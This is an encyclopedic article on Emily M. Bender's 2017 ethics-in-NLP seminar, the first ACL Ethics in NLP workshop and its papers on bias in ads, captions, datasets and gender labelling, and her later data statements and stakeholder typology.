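# Emily M. Bender's Ethics Teaching in Language Technology and the 2017 Ethics in NLP Workshop

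## The first University of Washington seminar on ethics in NLP, winter 2017

Emily M. Bender is an American linguist at the University of Washington in Seattle. In the winter quarter of 2017, she taught a ten-week seminar there on the ethics of language technology. That April, she and five colleagues ran the first workshop on the subject at a conference of her field's main scholarly society.

Bender trained as a linguist, not a computer scientist. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2000 Stanford dissertation on sentences in African American Vernacular English that leave out the verb "to be" (as in "she nice"). This is a topic in language variation, the systematic differences in how groups speak the same language. She also works on grammar engineering, in which linguists write down a language's rules in a form that a computer can run over large amounts of text to find where the rules fail. The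 University of Washington hired her in 2003, and she set up its professional master's programme in computational linguistics, which she has directed since 2005. In *The Power of Linguistics*, a 2020 episode of the Radical A.I. podcast, she recalled feeling like an outsider in the field she was preparing her students for.

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building computer systems that handle human language, for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and text generation. Its main society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose European and North American chapters hold their own conferences. In the years before the seminar, the ACL's annual meeting drew about 1,000 people.

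### The discussion before 2017

French researchers had started earlier than most. From 2010, Gilles Adda, Karën Fort and others objected to the field's reliance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers pay workers very small sums to label data and the workers have little legal recourse if a client wrongs them. This led to an Ethics and Big Data Charter, a form on which the makers of a dataset record its origins, legal status and any special requirements. Hardly anyone used the form, but Fort and Couillault (2016) noticed in *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys* that talking about it got colleagues interested. A study day followed in 2014 under the French NLP society ATALA, and then a workshop at the 2015 French NLP conference.

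Fort and Alain Couillault then surveyed the field. Their French questionnaire ran from 23 June to 30 July 2015, and 102 people finished it. An international version went out over mailing lists in September, and 200 of its 263 participants finished it.

| | French survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have turned down a project for ethical reasons | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| Think the public does not know the tools' limits and possibilities | 75% | 91% |
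| Think the authorities do not know them | 68% | 78.5% |
| Teach in a programme with some ethics training | 14.7% | 19% |
| Want ethics among the topics in conference calls for papers | 59.8% | 77% |

Of the international respondents, 52.5% considered themselves responsible for the uses of what they built and 44.5% did not. Fort and Couillault suggest that more of the French respondents had turned work down perhaps because European funding rules require an ethics self-assessment. The wording may also have contributed, since the French question asked about refusing *or limiting* a project and the international one only about refusing. Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards concern for ethics. They also treat 200 answers as a fair share of a community of 1,000, but people who finish a questionnaire about ethics are probably not typical of their colleagues. This bias is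 less likely to explain the low figure for teaching, since such a group would be expected to overstate it. In 2016 the French group also published a special journal issue, *TAL et éthique*, which Fort, Adda and Cohen edited.

Most English-speaking researchers met the subject through a different paper, *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016). Dirk Hovy, an NLP researcher then in Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit, who worked on the ethics of technology in Delft, presented it at the ACL's annual meeting in Berlin that August. They had searched the ACL's online archive for words beginning with "ethic" and found three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a single paper, mostly about the legal status and quality of datasets. Their explanation is that ethics boards examine experiments on people, whereas NLP had mostly worked on newspapers and novels, at a distance from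 the people who wrote them. Social media removed that distance, because the writers are now living people whose language reveals a good deal about them.

Hovy and Spruit proposed terms for ethical problems in NLP. *Exclusion* happens when a system learns from the language of some groups and then works badly for others. They cite findings that standard tools were less accurate on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. *Overgeneralization* is a modeling fault that produces false conclusions about people. An email congratulating someone on their retirement on their thirtieth birthday is funny, but the same technique can be used to guess religion or sexual orientation. Such false guesses can also contribute to *bias confirmation*, the strengthening of prejudices people already hold. The paper's closest example of this is the gendered use of language.

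Two more terms, *overexposure* and *underexposure*, concern what researchers choose to study. Overexposure is the risk that, if many papers reported that one group's language was hard to process, readers might come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Underexposure is neglect. For example, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages in a sample of Twitter messages from 2013 had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. The last term, *dual use*, is the possibility that a technology built for one purpose is turned to a harmful one. For example, methods for detecting fake reviews can also be used to generate them.

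Bender's lists of these concepts vary. Her 2017 slides list exclusion, overgeneralization, overexposure, underexposure and dual use. Her slides for a later talk (Bender, 2024) replace underexposure with bias confirmation, as Hovy and Spruit do in their conclusion. In the later slides, she also credits Hovy and Spruit with raising awareness "within English-language NLP circles", a qualification that leaves room to credit French researchers.

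### How the course came about

Bender said on the podcast that Lesley Carmichael of Microsoft, a member of the master's programme's advisory board, had suggested to her that the curriculum should include something on ethics. Bender agreed and looked for someone else to teach it. She thought of Ryan Calo in the law school but could not get his attention, found nobody else, and concluded, "Well, I guess it's me." This was in late 2016, a date that also appears in her short biography in *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum*, a 2020 tutorial by Bender, Hovy and Schofield.

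Bender collected everything she could find about language technology going wrong, which she called "disaster stories". One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved on Twitter until the company shut it down. She especially wanted to know what was different about language, since a broader discussion of fairness in machine learning was already under way. This account is her own and dates from more than three years later, but she takes little credit in it. She says the idea came from industry and that she first wanted someone else to teach the seminar.

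### The ten weeks

Bender summarized the course in a talk at the university that October. The slides, *Ethics in NLP seminar recap* (2017), set out four kinds of question: what has gone wrong or could go wrong, which frameworks help analyse these problems in ethical terms, which practices reduce them, and how to bring the rest of the field into the discussion.

The first week covered Hovy and Spruit's paper and the obstacles to better practice. One obstacle was a "maverick-y" culture in computer science, above all in start-ups. Another was the lack of any single means of enforcement, since NLP had nothing like the review boards that must approve medical experiments before they begin. The third was getting people to care. Some dismiss ethics as common sense, and others say commercial pressure leaves no time for it. The remedy on the slide is to lead by example and keep up a broad discussion,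 which is a weak answer to the second obstacle because nobody is required to follow an example.

The seminar spent weeks two and three on philosophy. Each student read two texts, at least one by an author whose perspective differed greatly from the student's own life experience, and came ready to explain how the author defined ethics and what it had to do with NLP. Bender did not want a course that treated everyone but the Greeks and their heirs as marginal. Because students had read different things, nobody had to pretend to have read everything. One student wrote in the course evaluation that this made it easier to ask questions, a benefit Bender had not planned. She banned the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. She said on the podcast that it is a poor model of what language technology does to people, and that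 people like it because it "doesn't challenge anyone's privilege". She also acknowledged that the move from philosophy to the disaster stories "was not smooth at all", and by 2020 she was thinking of reducing the philosophy.

### Sweeney's study of advertisements

For week four, on discrimination, Bender recommended a study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard to anyone who would read just one thing. A search for Sweeney's name had brought up the advertisement "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records but had no arrest record for her. It did have one for a Kristen Lindquist, but a search for her name brought up no Instant Checkmate advertisement.

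To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She found 2,184 full names of real people with these first names by searching Google for the first name plus a degree ("Ebony PhD") and by using PeekYou, a people-search site. Of the photographs she found, 88% of those for the "black" names showed black people and 96% of those for the "white" names showed white people, so the first name was a good stand-in for race. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carries Google's advertisements, and cleared the browser's stored data each time.

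The searches produced 5,337 advertisements. Several companies were selling public records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". On Reuters, its advertisements appeared 488 times with black-identifying names, and 291 of these (60%) contained the word, compared with 308 of 638 (48%) for white-identifying names. If race made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. (Sweeney elsewhere gives the total of "arrest" advertisements on Reuters as 544, but these counts add up to 599, which matches her significance test.) On Google's own site, 92% of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names, though the second figure is based on only 66 advertisements.

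Sweeney also used a test from American employment law. Regulators compare the share of each group that avoids a bad outcome, and they suspect discrimination if one share is less than 80% of the other. On Reuters, 40% of the advertisements for black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 52% of those for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77%. The rule does not apply to advertising, so the ratio only gives a sense of scale.

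Some names did not fit the pattern. Dustin, a "white" name, drew "arrest" advertisements 81% of the time, while Imani, a "black" name, mostly drew neutral ones. Sweeney also could not tell from outside why the difference arose. Advertisers give Google several texts and a bid, and Google decides which text to show. Instant Checkmate told her that it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names and had not sorted by first name. If so, the difference arose in ad delivery, and Sweeney left open whether Google's technology was passing on a bias already present in society. For Bender's purposes, the cause mattered less than the harm to people who had never used the system.

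### From word embeddings to a code of ethics

In week five, the seminar discussed the assumption, common in NLP, that a large enough collection of text is a good source of facts about the world. Texts record what people choose to mention, from their own points of view. The technical example was word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it. In the recap, Bender credits Li Zilles with describing the error as using "descriptive models prescriptively". An embedding may describe quite accurately how people write about women or immigrants, but it causes problems when a system acts on that description.

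Robyn Speer gave an example in an April 2017 blog post, published after the seminar but before the recap. As Bender retold it on the podcast, Speer built a system to predict a restaurant's star rating from the text of a review, and it rated Mexican restaurants too low. The word "Mexican" often appears near hostile talk about immigration in general web text, so the system treated the word as negative. Speer removed some of the bias, and the predictions improved. The same week of the seminar also covered chatbots and voice assistants, including their risks to privacy and their tendency to reinforce gender stereotypes.

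In week six the class examined a draft code of ethics by Hal Daumé III, an NLP researcher. In *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?* (2016), Daumé pointed out that engineers, computer scientists and linguists all had codes, while the ACL and the two main machine-learning bodies had none. His draft, which he described as mostly "copy and paste" from those codes, covers duties to the public, duties in research, and duties to students and colleagues. For instance, researchers should be realistic in their claims, protect the identity of research subjects and minimise the harm their systems do. The last part says that violating the code is inconsistent with membership of the society.

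Bender asked the students what was missing from the draft, what did not belong there, and whether the ACL should adopt something like it. She also asked for cases that break one of the rules but are still ethical. This last question matters most because a code that carries a penalty needs rules that hold up in unusual cases. By 2020 Bender had grown wary of this language. She said on the podcast that codes were worth discussing, but that the word "ethics" makes people feel that someone is judging their morals, and that talk of balancing everyone's needs assumes a level playing field that does not exist. She preferred "societal impacts", a phrase that appears in the title of *Linguistics 575* as she taught it in 2025.

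### Value sensitive design

In week seven, the seminar covered value sensitive design, the method that most shaped Bender's later work. It is a set of methods for identifying the people a technology affects and designing it to support their values. Batya Friedman, a colleague at the university's Information School, had been researching it for some 25 years, and Bender got to know both Friedman and the method while teaching the seminar. Designers interview the people concerned, work through prompts on "envisioning cards", or write scenarios of what might happen once a technology is in wide use. The aim, according to the recap, is "better not best", which answers a complaint Bender often heard, that nothing can be done until everybody agrees on one ethical theory.

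The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system by choice or because they have no alternative, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. When an employer looks up Latanya Sweeney on a search engine, the employer is the direct stakeholder and Sweeney is the indirect one. A company that tested its product only on users would learn that the employer was satisfied, but not how the search affected Sweeney.

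After a week on other good practices, the class took up privacy, including whether researchers have a moral obligation to tell the public what NLP can extract from everything people post about themselves and others. The class spent the final week on NLP applications meant to address a social problem. Bender said later that she did not want to leave people with "It's all terrible. Burn it all down." Students asked how well each application worked, how they would evaluate it if nobody had, and what could go wrong with it.

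### What came next, and who else was teaching

Bender closed the recap with her next steps, which included the talk itself. She also planned to give two lectures on ethics in the introductory computational linguistics course, consider how to bring the subject into the rest of the master's programme, and finish a paper with Friedman. The two published a paper on data statements, a way of documenting language datasets, in 2018. The lectures addressed a weakness of electives, which reach only the students who already care about the subject. Neither the recap nor Bender's later account measures whether the seminar changed how its students went on to work.

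Others were teaching related courses. The ACL's *Ethics in NLP* page lists three more for 2017: Solon Barocas's on ethics and policy in data science at Cornell, Moritz Hardt's on fairness in machine learning at Berkeley, and Jill Dolata and Steven Bedrick's at Oregon Health & Science University. Bender's slides also mention a whole class by Michael Strube on the "dark side" of NLP. Hovy and Spruit had already heard of NLP curricula that dealt with social implications, and about a fifth of Fort and Couillault's international respondents reported an ethics class where they taught.

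## The first ACL workshop on Ethics in NLP, April 2017

The workshop met in Valencia, Spain, on 4 April 2017, just after Bender's seminar ended, as part of the conference of the ACL's European chapter (EACL). Its six organisers were Bender; Hovy and Spruit, who had presented their paper on the social impact of NLP eight months earlier; Margaret Mitchell of Google; Michael Strube of the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS); and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In their introduction to the proceedings, *Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, Hovy, Spruit, Mitchell and colleagues (2017) hoped that the day would "kickstart a recurring theme" for later NLP conferences. The sponsors were Bloomberg and two of the organisers' employers, Google and HITS.

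The organisers accepted 13 papers, four of them as talks, eight as posters and one as a demonstration. They paired each talk with a discussant from outside the authors' field. The invited speakers were Graeme Hirst, an NLP professor at Toronto; Joanna Bryson, who worked on artificial intelligence at Bath; Jason Baldridge, co-founder of the company People Pattern; and Quirine Eijkman, who studied security and human rights at Leiden. The programme ended with a panel discussion. The programme committee, which reviews submissions, had more than 150 members, including Adda and Fort from the French group, Daumé, Barocas, and Ryan Calo, the law professor whom Bender had once wanted to teach her seminar.

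It is hard to tell how much of this was Bender's doing. She signed the introduction with the other five organisers and co-edited the proceedings. The programme assigns the welcome and concluding remarks to Hovy, Mitchell, Spruit and Strube, but not to Bender or Wallach, and the proceedings don't record how the six divided the rest of the work. She was one of six co-organisers, and any claim that she had a larger role would be a guess. Rachael Tatman, then at the University of Washington's linguistics department, also thanked Bender and several colleagues for comments on a paper about YouTube.

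### Captions that depend on the speaker

Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used videos from an internet trend called the "accent tag". People film themselves saying where they come from and then reading aloud a list of words that different regions pronounce differently, such as "lawyer" and "caramel". Tatman checked YouTube's automatic captions by hand for 80 of these speakers, eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. She measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken.

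The captions were least accurate for Scottish speakers. Tatman considered whether this was because Scotland is a small market, but New Zealand has fewer people and about the same income per head, and its speakers had the second-lowest error rate. The captions were also less accurate for women than for men. This gap was widest in New Zealand and New England, and the captions were not reliably better for women in any region. The gender gap surprised Tatman because some earlier studies of speech recognition had found the opposite.

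Pitch was one possible reason, since recognisers tend to make more errors on high voices. To test this, Tatman recorded an American woman reading the list, shifted the recording up and down in steps of 20 hertz to make seven versions, and uploaded them all. YouTube made 9 errors in 434 words, about 2% (the paper's ".002" is a slip), and pitch had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the pitch explanation, because the woman had read slowly and clearly, and so few errors left little room for pitch to make a difference.

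Tatman thought unbalanced training data was the more likely cause, but Google's system was proprietary, so she could not check its data. In TIMIT, a widely used collection of recorded speech, about 69% of the speech comes from men. Another collection, Switchboard, has too few women, Southerners and people without a college education. She asked researchers to collect balanced samples or at least document the imbalances, which is close to what Bender and Friedman proposed a year later.

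The error rates should not be read as typical of YouTube. A recogniser normally uses the surrounding words to work out what someone has said, but a word list has no such context. The words were also chosen because their pronunciation varies. These difficulties applied to every group, so they do not explain why the captions were worse for some groups than for others. The small sample is a bigger limitation, with 16 people per region and one recording of each.

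A second study the same year supported the finding about dialect but not the one about gender. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, compared YouTube's speech recognition with Microsoft's on four dialects of American English. YouTube's error rates differed by dialect and race, and were lowest for white speakers and for speakers of General American, the accent with the fewest regional features. The differences in Microsoft's error rates were not statistically reliable, and neither system had a reliable gap between men and women. More recently, Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, studied the same question for Spanish. YouTube offers a single automatic captioning option for the language, which is official in 21 countries.

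### Gender as a category

Two of the four talks were about gender. Programs can guess fairly well whether a man or a woman wrote a text. In *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017) examined whether the clues these programs use can be treated as facts about how men and women write. They studied 401 Dutch-language novels, some of them translations, that had been bestsellers or popular library loans in the Netherlands. They began with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion and work. The women's and men's novels differed significantly in 48 of 66 categories, mostly in ways that matched stereotypes. The women used more words for feelings, the home and the body, and the men used more numbers and more words about work.

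However, few of the women in the general fiction category had written in Dutch, so a difference between women and men could be one between translations and originals. Dutch publishing also has a subgenre called the "literary thriller", which is partly defined by having a female author. Koolen and van Cranenburgh therefore compiled a second set of 50 novels, all written in Dutch and nominated for one of two literary prizes. In this set, the difference in words about work almost disappeared, although a few other differences grew. The averages also hid some variation. Some of the nominated men used fewer words about the body than the women did, and a similar number used more.

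They then trained a classifier on word frequencies in the first set. On held-out novels from that set, it identified the author's gender correctly for 321 of 387 (83%), compared with 36 of 50 (72%) for the prize nominees. Among the nominees, it attributed 12 of the 24 women's novels to men, but only 2 of the 26 men's novels to women. With 50 books, chance could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain such one-sided errors. The classifier had probably learned, in part, what sort of novel by a woman becomes a bestseller.

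Koolen and van Cranenburgh also had to decide where to put a novel that a transgender man had published before his transition. They counted him as male and said so in the paper. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, wanted this kind of openness to be normal. Brian Larson's paper gives four pieces of advice:

- State what theory of gender the study relies on.
- Leave gender out unless the research question needs it.
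- Explain how each person or text got its label.
- When asking people for their gender, respect the difficulty some will have in answering.

Larson does not say which theory is right. For example, a survey with the options "male" and "female" may suit a study of how people see themselves in everyday terms, but not a study of people who resist those terms. The third piece of advice matters most for judging results. Larson describes a 2010 study that found Twitter users of each gender partly through fraternities, sororities and hygiene products, and tried to predict their gender from their tweets. If researchers pick people because they behave in a stereotypically male or female way, a program will find stereotypes in what they write. Larson thinks people's own answers are the best source of gender labels, preferably typed into an open text box. In an earlier study by Larson, participants gave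 eight labels this way, which Larson sorted into two groups named "Gender F" and "Gender M" so that readers would notice that the grouping was a choice.

Even good papers at the workshop fell short of this standard. Tatman declined to guess anyone's race from a video, but her paper does not explain how she decided who was a man and who was a woman. One of Larson's reviewers objected to the second piece of advice because researchers who stop recording gender can't find out whether a system works worse for women. Larson answered that gender is necessary in such a check, and that the other three rules then apply. That seems right, but it requires researchers to plan the check before they collect the data. Larson also asked peer reviewers to expect an explanation of gender labels, and suggested a supplement for authors who run out of space. Ethics reviewers at later conferences used this advice.

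### What is in the datasets, and who can get them

Biased text can come from people paid by researchers to write it, as well as from the open web. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) studied the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs for training systems to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its developers showed online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for a new caption that was definitely true, might be true, or was definitely false. With only the caption, workers had to fill in the scene from their own assumptions.

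Rudinger and colleagues measured which words in the new captions went with which words in the originals. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ]

Here w₁ is a word in the original caption and w₂ a word in the worker's caption. A score of zero means the two are unrelated, and a high score means w₁ makes w₂ much more likely. Because the measure can exaggerate the importance of rare words, they ignored pairs that occurred fewer than five times and ran a separate significance test on the rest.

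When the original caption mentioned "women", the five most strongly associated words included "husbands" and "gossip", which both easily passed the test. The list for "men" included "supervisors" and "contractors", but neither passed. The stereotypes seemed strongest when the new caption only had to be possibly true. Rudinger and colleagues suspect that this instruction invites people to guess, which makes it easy to fall back on stereotypes. Some individual captions were much worse than the word lists. Given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote, "The Muslims are terrorists." A reviewer suggested that workers asked for a false caption may have tried to be outrageously false, but this worker had been asked for one that might be true.

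Associations with race were weaker, partly because many workers made a caption false by swapping one nationality or race for another. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their results don't rule out racial stereotypes, since gender is easier to see in a photograph and some groups appear too rarely to measure. They found the stereotypes in SNLI but did not train a system on the data, so the study doesn't show how much a trained system would reproduce them.

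Anyone can download SNLI and repeat this analysis. In *A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community*, Margot Mieskes (2017) examined how often that is possible. Mieskes manually checked 1,758 papers from five NLP conferences in 2016 and found 704 that had collected new data or changed existing data. About two-thirds of these linked to the data, and nearly a third gave no link. Roughly one link in six was already dead, usually because it pointed to a researcher's page at a university or institute. Only about a fifth of the datasets were on public hosting services, which do not depend on where the datasets' creators work.

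About a third of the 704 papers used social media posts or other sensitive data, and only some 3.5% of that third reported removing people's identities. Mieskes acknowledges that others may have done so without mentioning it, but some papers included the names or aliases of real users in their examples. She checked what papers reported without contacting their authors or opening the datasets, so the study measures reporting better than conduct. To improve reporting, she proposed giving authors an extra page to describe how they had collected and treated their data, and having both authors and reviewers work through a checklist.

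### Who should decide

Mieskes and Larson both relied on reviewers, who see a project only when it is finished. In *Ethical by Design* (2017), Jochen Leidner and Vassilis Plachouras, who worked in research at Thomson Reuters, wanted somebody to be able to stop a project earlier. They adapted their principles from "privacy by design", a set of rules by the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian. Their main idea is to plan for ethical problems at every stage, from basic research to delivery, instead of reacting to them afterwards.

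Leidner and Plachouras propose that each company or institute set up an ethics review board. A scientist or product manager sends the board a short description of a new project, and the board identifies the direct and indirect stakeholders and the values at stake, a step borrowed from value sensitive design. If the board approves the project, it later reviews the detailed plans, then reviews the product at regular intervals once it is in use. The board can veto a project at the start, when stopping costs least. Its members need not share an ethical theory. They would include some outsiders, and workers' representatives where a project might replace jobs.

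Leidner and Plachouras tested their proposed ethics review board in thought experiments on two past cases. In 1978 a version of the Unix spelling checker emailed any word it did not recognise to its programmer, who wanted to improve the dictionary. More recently, automated accounts had flooded a Twitter hashtag that Mexican activists were using against violence and corruption. They argued that a board would reject the second project at once but could easily miss the problem with the first, because it lay in one small function that a programmer might forget to mention. This is a fair criticism of their own plan, but a harder problem is that the company would appoint and pay the board. They wanted the board to report to senior management separately from the project teams, which would protect it from those teams but not from the company.

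Perhaps for this reason, the paper also lists eight responses an employee can make alone, in order of seriousness. The mildest is keeping a record of the facts. Others include refusing to take part, resigning, informing regulators or journalists, and protesting publicly. One reviewer called it naive to expect people to turn down unethical work. Leidner and Plachouras replied that NLP specialists were in such demand that none of them could use the need to feed a family as an excuse. That was probably true of many people in the field at the time, but perhaps not of employees whose visas depended on their jobs.

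Strube also wanted stricter rules. In *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), a report his institute, HITS, published on the day of the workshop, he argued that computational linguistics should keep to the same standards as medical research and that scientists should know how others could misuse their work.

In *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP*, Tyler Schnoebelen (2017) argued that acting ethically requires a focus on goals. Many NLP systems sort people into categories, so the goals considered should include those of the people being sorted as well as the customer's. His main example is a model that detects criminality, and he finds problems in its training data, categories and outcomes. His approach goes further than a test for bias, because a team could make such a model equally accurate for every group without asking whether the people it labels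 have anything to gain from it. Those people are indirect stakeholders, as Sweeney was. Schnoebelen also wrote a summary of the workshop, from which Bender later adopted the phrase "language means people".

The other six papers covered automated scoring, data protection, shared tasks (competitions in which teams build systems for the same problem), clinical records, health research on social media, and systems that generate text.

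### After Valencia

A second workshop followed in 2018, the last in the series that the ACL lists on its *Ethics in NLP* page. By then the subject was spreading to other parts of the conferences. In 2018 Yulia Tsvetkov, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Rob Voigt, who had all been on the Valencia programme committee, taught the tutorial "Socially Responsible NLP" at the conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL). Mitchell and Prabhakaran helped to teach another, on bias and fairness, at a major NLP conference in 2019. In 2020 the main conference at the ACL's annual meeting had a track for papers on ethics.

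## The 2019 typology of risks and the use of documentation

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) recall in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* that Bender's paper with Friedman grew out of a conversation over coffee after Friedman's guest lecture on value sensitive design in the 2017 seminar. They came up with the data statement, a structured description of a language dataset that records why someone collected it, whose language it contains and who annotated it. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) wanted one in every paper that presents or uses a dataset, and in the documentation of every NLP system. Three months after the paper came out, Bender gave a talk in Cambridge in which she categorized the people language technology can harm and considered which of these harms a data statement might help with.

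### What a data statement records

Developers often train a system on the language of one population and then apply it to another. Bender and Friedman distinguish three sources of the unfairness that can follow. Pre-existing bias comes from society, and a system learns it from what people wrote. Technical bias comes from engineering constraints, such as the order in which a program processes data. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for. They designed data statements mainly for pre-existing and emergent bias.

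NLP papers at the time usually explained how the annotation worked, but rarely described the speakers or the annotators. In two surveys of conference papers, one of them Bender's, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English. Medicine already had reporting guidelines under which researchers should describe trial participants, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to a particular patient.

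The long form has nine fields. Bender and Friedman tried it on a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The right-hand column summarizes what they wrote.

| Field | What it records | Hate speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the collectors chose, and why | Tweets found mostly through contentious search terms, to study automatic detection |
| Language variety | A standard language code and a description in words | English, including Australian and American; other varieties unknown |
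| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, number of speakers, any disordered speech | Over 1,500 accounts, probably mostly white; gender unknown |
| Annotator demographic | Much the same, plus relevant training | 1,065 online workers, known only by country; 16 experts, 13 of them women, mostly native speakers of Danish |
| Speech situation | Time, place, spoken or written, edited or spontaneous, intended audience | Informal tweets from 2013 to 2015, about 23% of them reacting to one Australian television show |
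| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mostly about Islam; sexist ones mostly about the show, or from people denying that they were sexist |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio and video | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant, such as who the collectors were | Nothing entered |
| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any earlier datasets it draws on | Not applicable |

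The show was *My Kitchen Rules*, a cooking contest. If a company trained a filter on these tweets, the filter's examples of sexism would come largely from arguments over that programme, which is hard to guess from the dataset's name. Gaps in the documentation are also informative. Bender and Friedman recommend stating plainly when something is unknown, and giving ranges instead of exact figures where details could identify people.

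The short form is a summary of 60 to 100 words with a pointer to the long form. It belongs in any paper that trains or tests a system on an existing dataset, even a well-known one, so that researchers check each time that the data suits their purpose.

Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information is at hand. They based this on two cases, the tweets and a set of 49 interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda. Friedman supplied the information for the interviews, so outsiders would probably need longer. Bender and Friedman conceded that they could not test the benefits in advance, so they wrote scenarios, including one in which the plan backfires. In it, the ACL proposes compulsory, standardised data statements in 2026 and adopts a standard in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions then drops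 sharply because the ACL rejects them for missing or inadequate statements, while other researchers stop making new datasets because they can copy the statement of an old one. They therefore recommended wide voluntary use and mentoring before any standard.

### Five groups of people

Bender presented the typology at the University of Cambridge on 25 March 2019. Her slides, *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology* (2019), start from value sensitive design's distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders. She divided the stakeholders into five groups.

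| Relation to the system | Group | Examples from Bender's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stakeholder | By choice | A voice assistant does not work for the user's language variety. Someone who relies on machine translation cannot tell how reliable it is. |
| Direct stakeholder | Not by choice | An automated interviewer handles an applicant's language variety badly, and the applicant gets a low score despite good answers. |
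| Indirect stakeholder | Subject of a query | A search for a person's name brings up an advertisement suggesting an arrest. Police arrest someone over a mistranslated post. |
| Indirect stakeholder | Contributor to a broad corpus | Automatic captions garble a speaker's words, so search engines cannot find them. A disease warning system fails in the speaker's community. |
| Indirect stakeholder | Subject of stereotypes | A system underrates a restaurant because of the name of its cuisine. A screening program rejects a CV because it lacks "masculine" hobbies. |

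Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in October 2017 after he posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning". He worked in a West Bank settlement. Facebook's software translated the greeting into the Hebrew for "attack them", according to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*. The bulldozer added to the officers' alarm because attackers had used such vehicles before, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed the mistake to Magid (2017), who gives the mistranslation as "hurt them" in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. The man counts as an indirect stakeholder because, although he used Facebook, the police relied on the translation.

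The restaurant example is Robyn Speer's. Speer showed how such a result comes about in a July 2017 tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, by taking the easiest option at every step. Speer took ready-made word embeddings computed from a crawl of the web, along with a standard list of positive and negative words. A simple classifier learned to tell the two kinds of word apart from their embeddings, and it was right about 95% of the words that Speer had held back for testing. Speer then scored a sentence by averaging over its words:

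score = average of [ log P(word is positive) − log P(word is negative) ]

Speer's program gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04. With "Chinese" the score was 1.41, and with "Mexican" it was 0.39. The program averages the scores of the sentence's six pieces, and only one piece changes, so "Mexican" itself must have scored about 10 points below "Italian", roughly as far as "imaginary" scored below "world-famous". Reviews of Mexican restaurants therefore lose points whenever they name the cuisine, although nobody made any decision about Mexican food.

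Google's Perspective, a product for spotting abusive comments, showed the same pattern. It rated the sentence about Mexican food 29% likely to be "toxic" and the one about Italian food 9%, as Speer reported in ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*.

The disease warning system is hypothetical, but Bender and Friedman had worked it out in detail in 2018, following an earlier scenario by David Jurgens and colleagues. An American hospital helps build a program that monitors Twitter for signs of infection, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it. One component picks out the tweets in English. It was trained on edited British and American text, so it discards most of Abuja's tweets as "not English", and doctors there order unnecessary tests. The people of Abuja never use the program and have no way of knowing that it is discarding their tweets.

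### Sorting by relation, and dividing the work

Bender thought Hovy and Spruit's list of kinds of problem was not a typology, and she started instead from the people involved. In *Societal impacts of NLP*, a talk to students, Bender (2020) said that developers have a responsibility to the people whose data they collect, the people who will use the technology and the people affected by others' use of it.

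The advantage of this approach is clearest when the same fault, such as poor recognition of a dialect, affects several groups. A customer whose voice assistant fails can return it, but a job applicant interviewed by an automated system cannot ask for a different interviewer, and a speaker whose captions are wrong may never find out. Only the customer's return shows up in the company's sales figures. A developer who sorted problems by technical cause would group all three together and could easily miss that difference.

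Bender also asked whose job it is to deal with these risks, and answered that it is everyone's, in different ways. For speakers of poorly represented language varieties, she divided the work as follows:

- Researchers and developers find out which varieties lack data, direct effort there and test more broadly.
- Buyers ask whether a system is likely to work for their clientele.
- Consumers ask whether it is likely to work for them.
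- Members of the public campaign for training data that reflects the people who will use the system.
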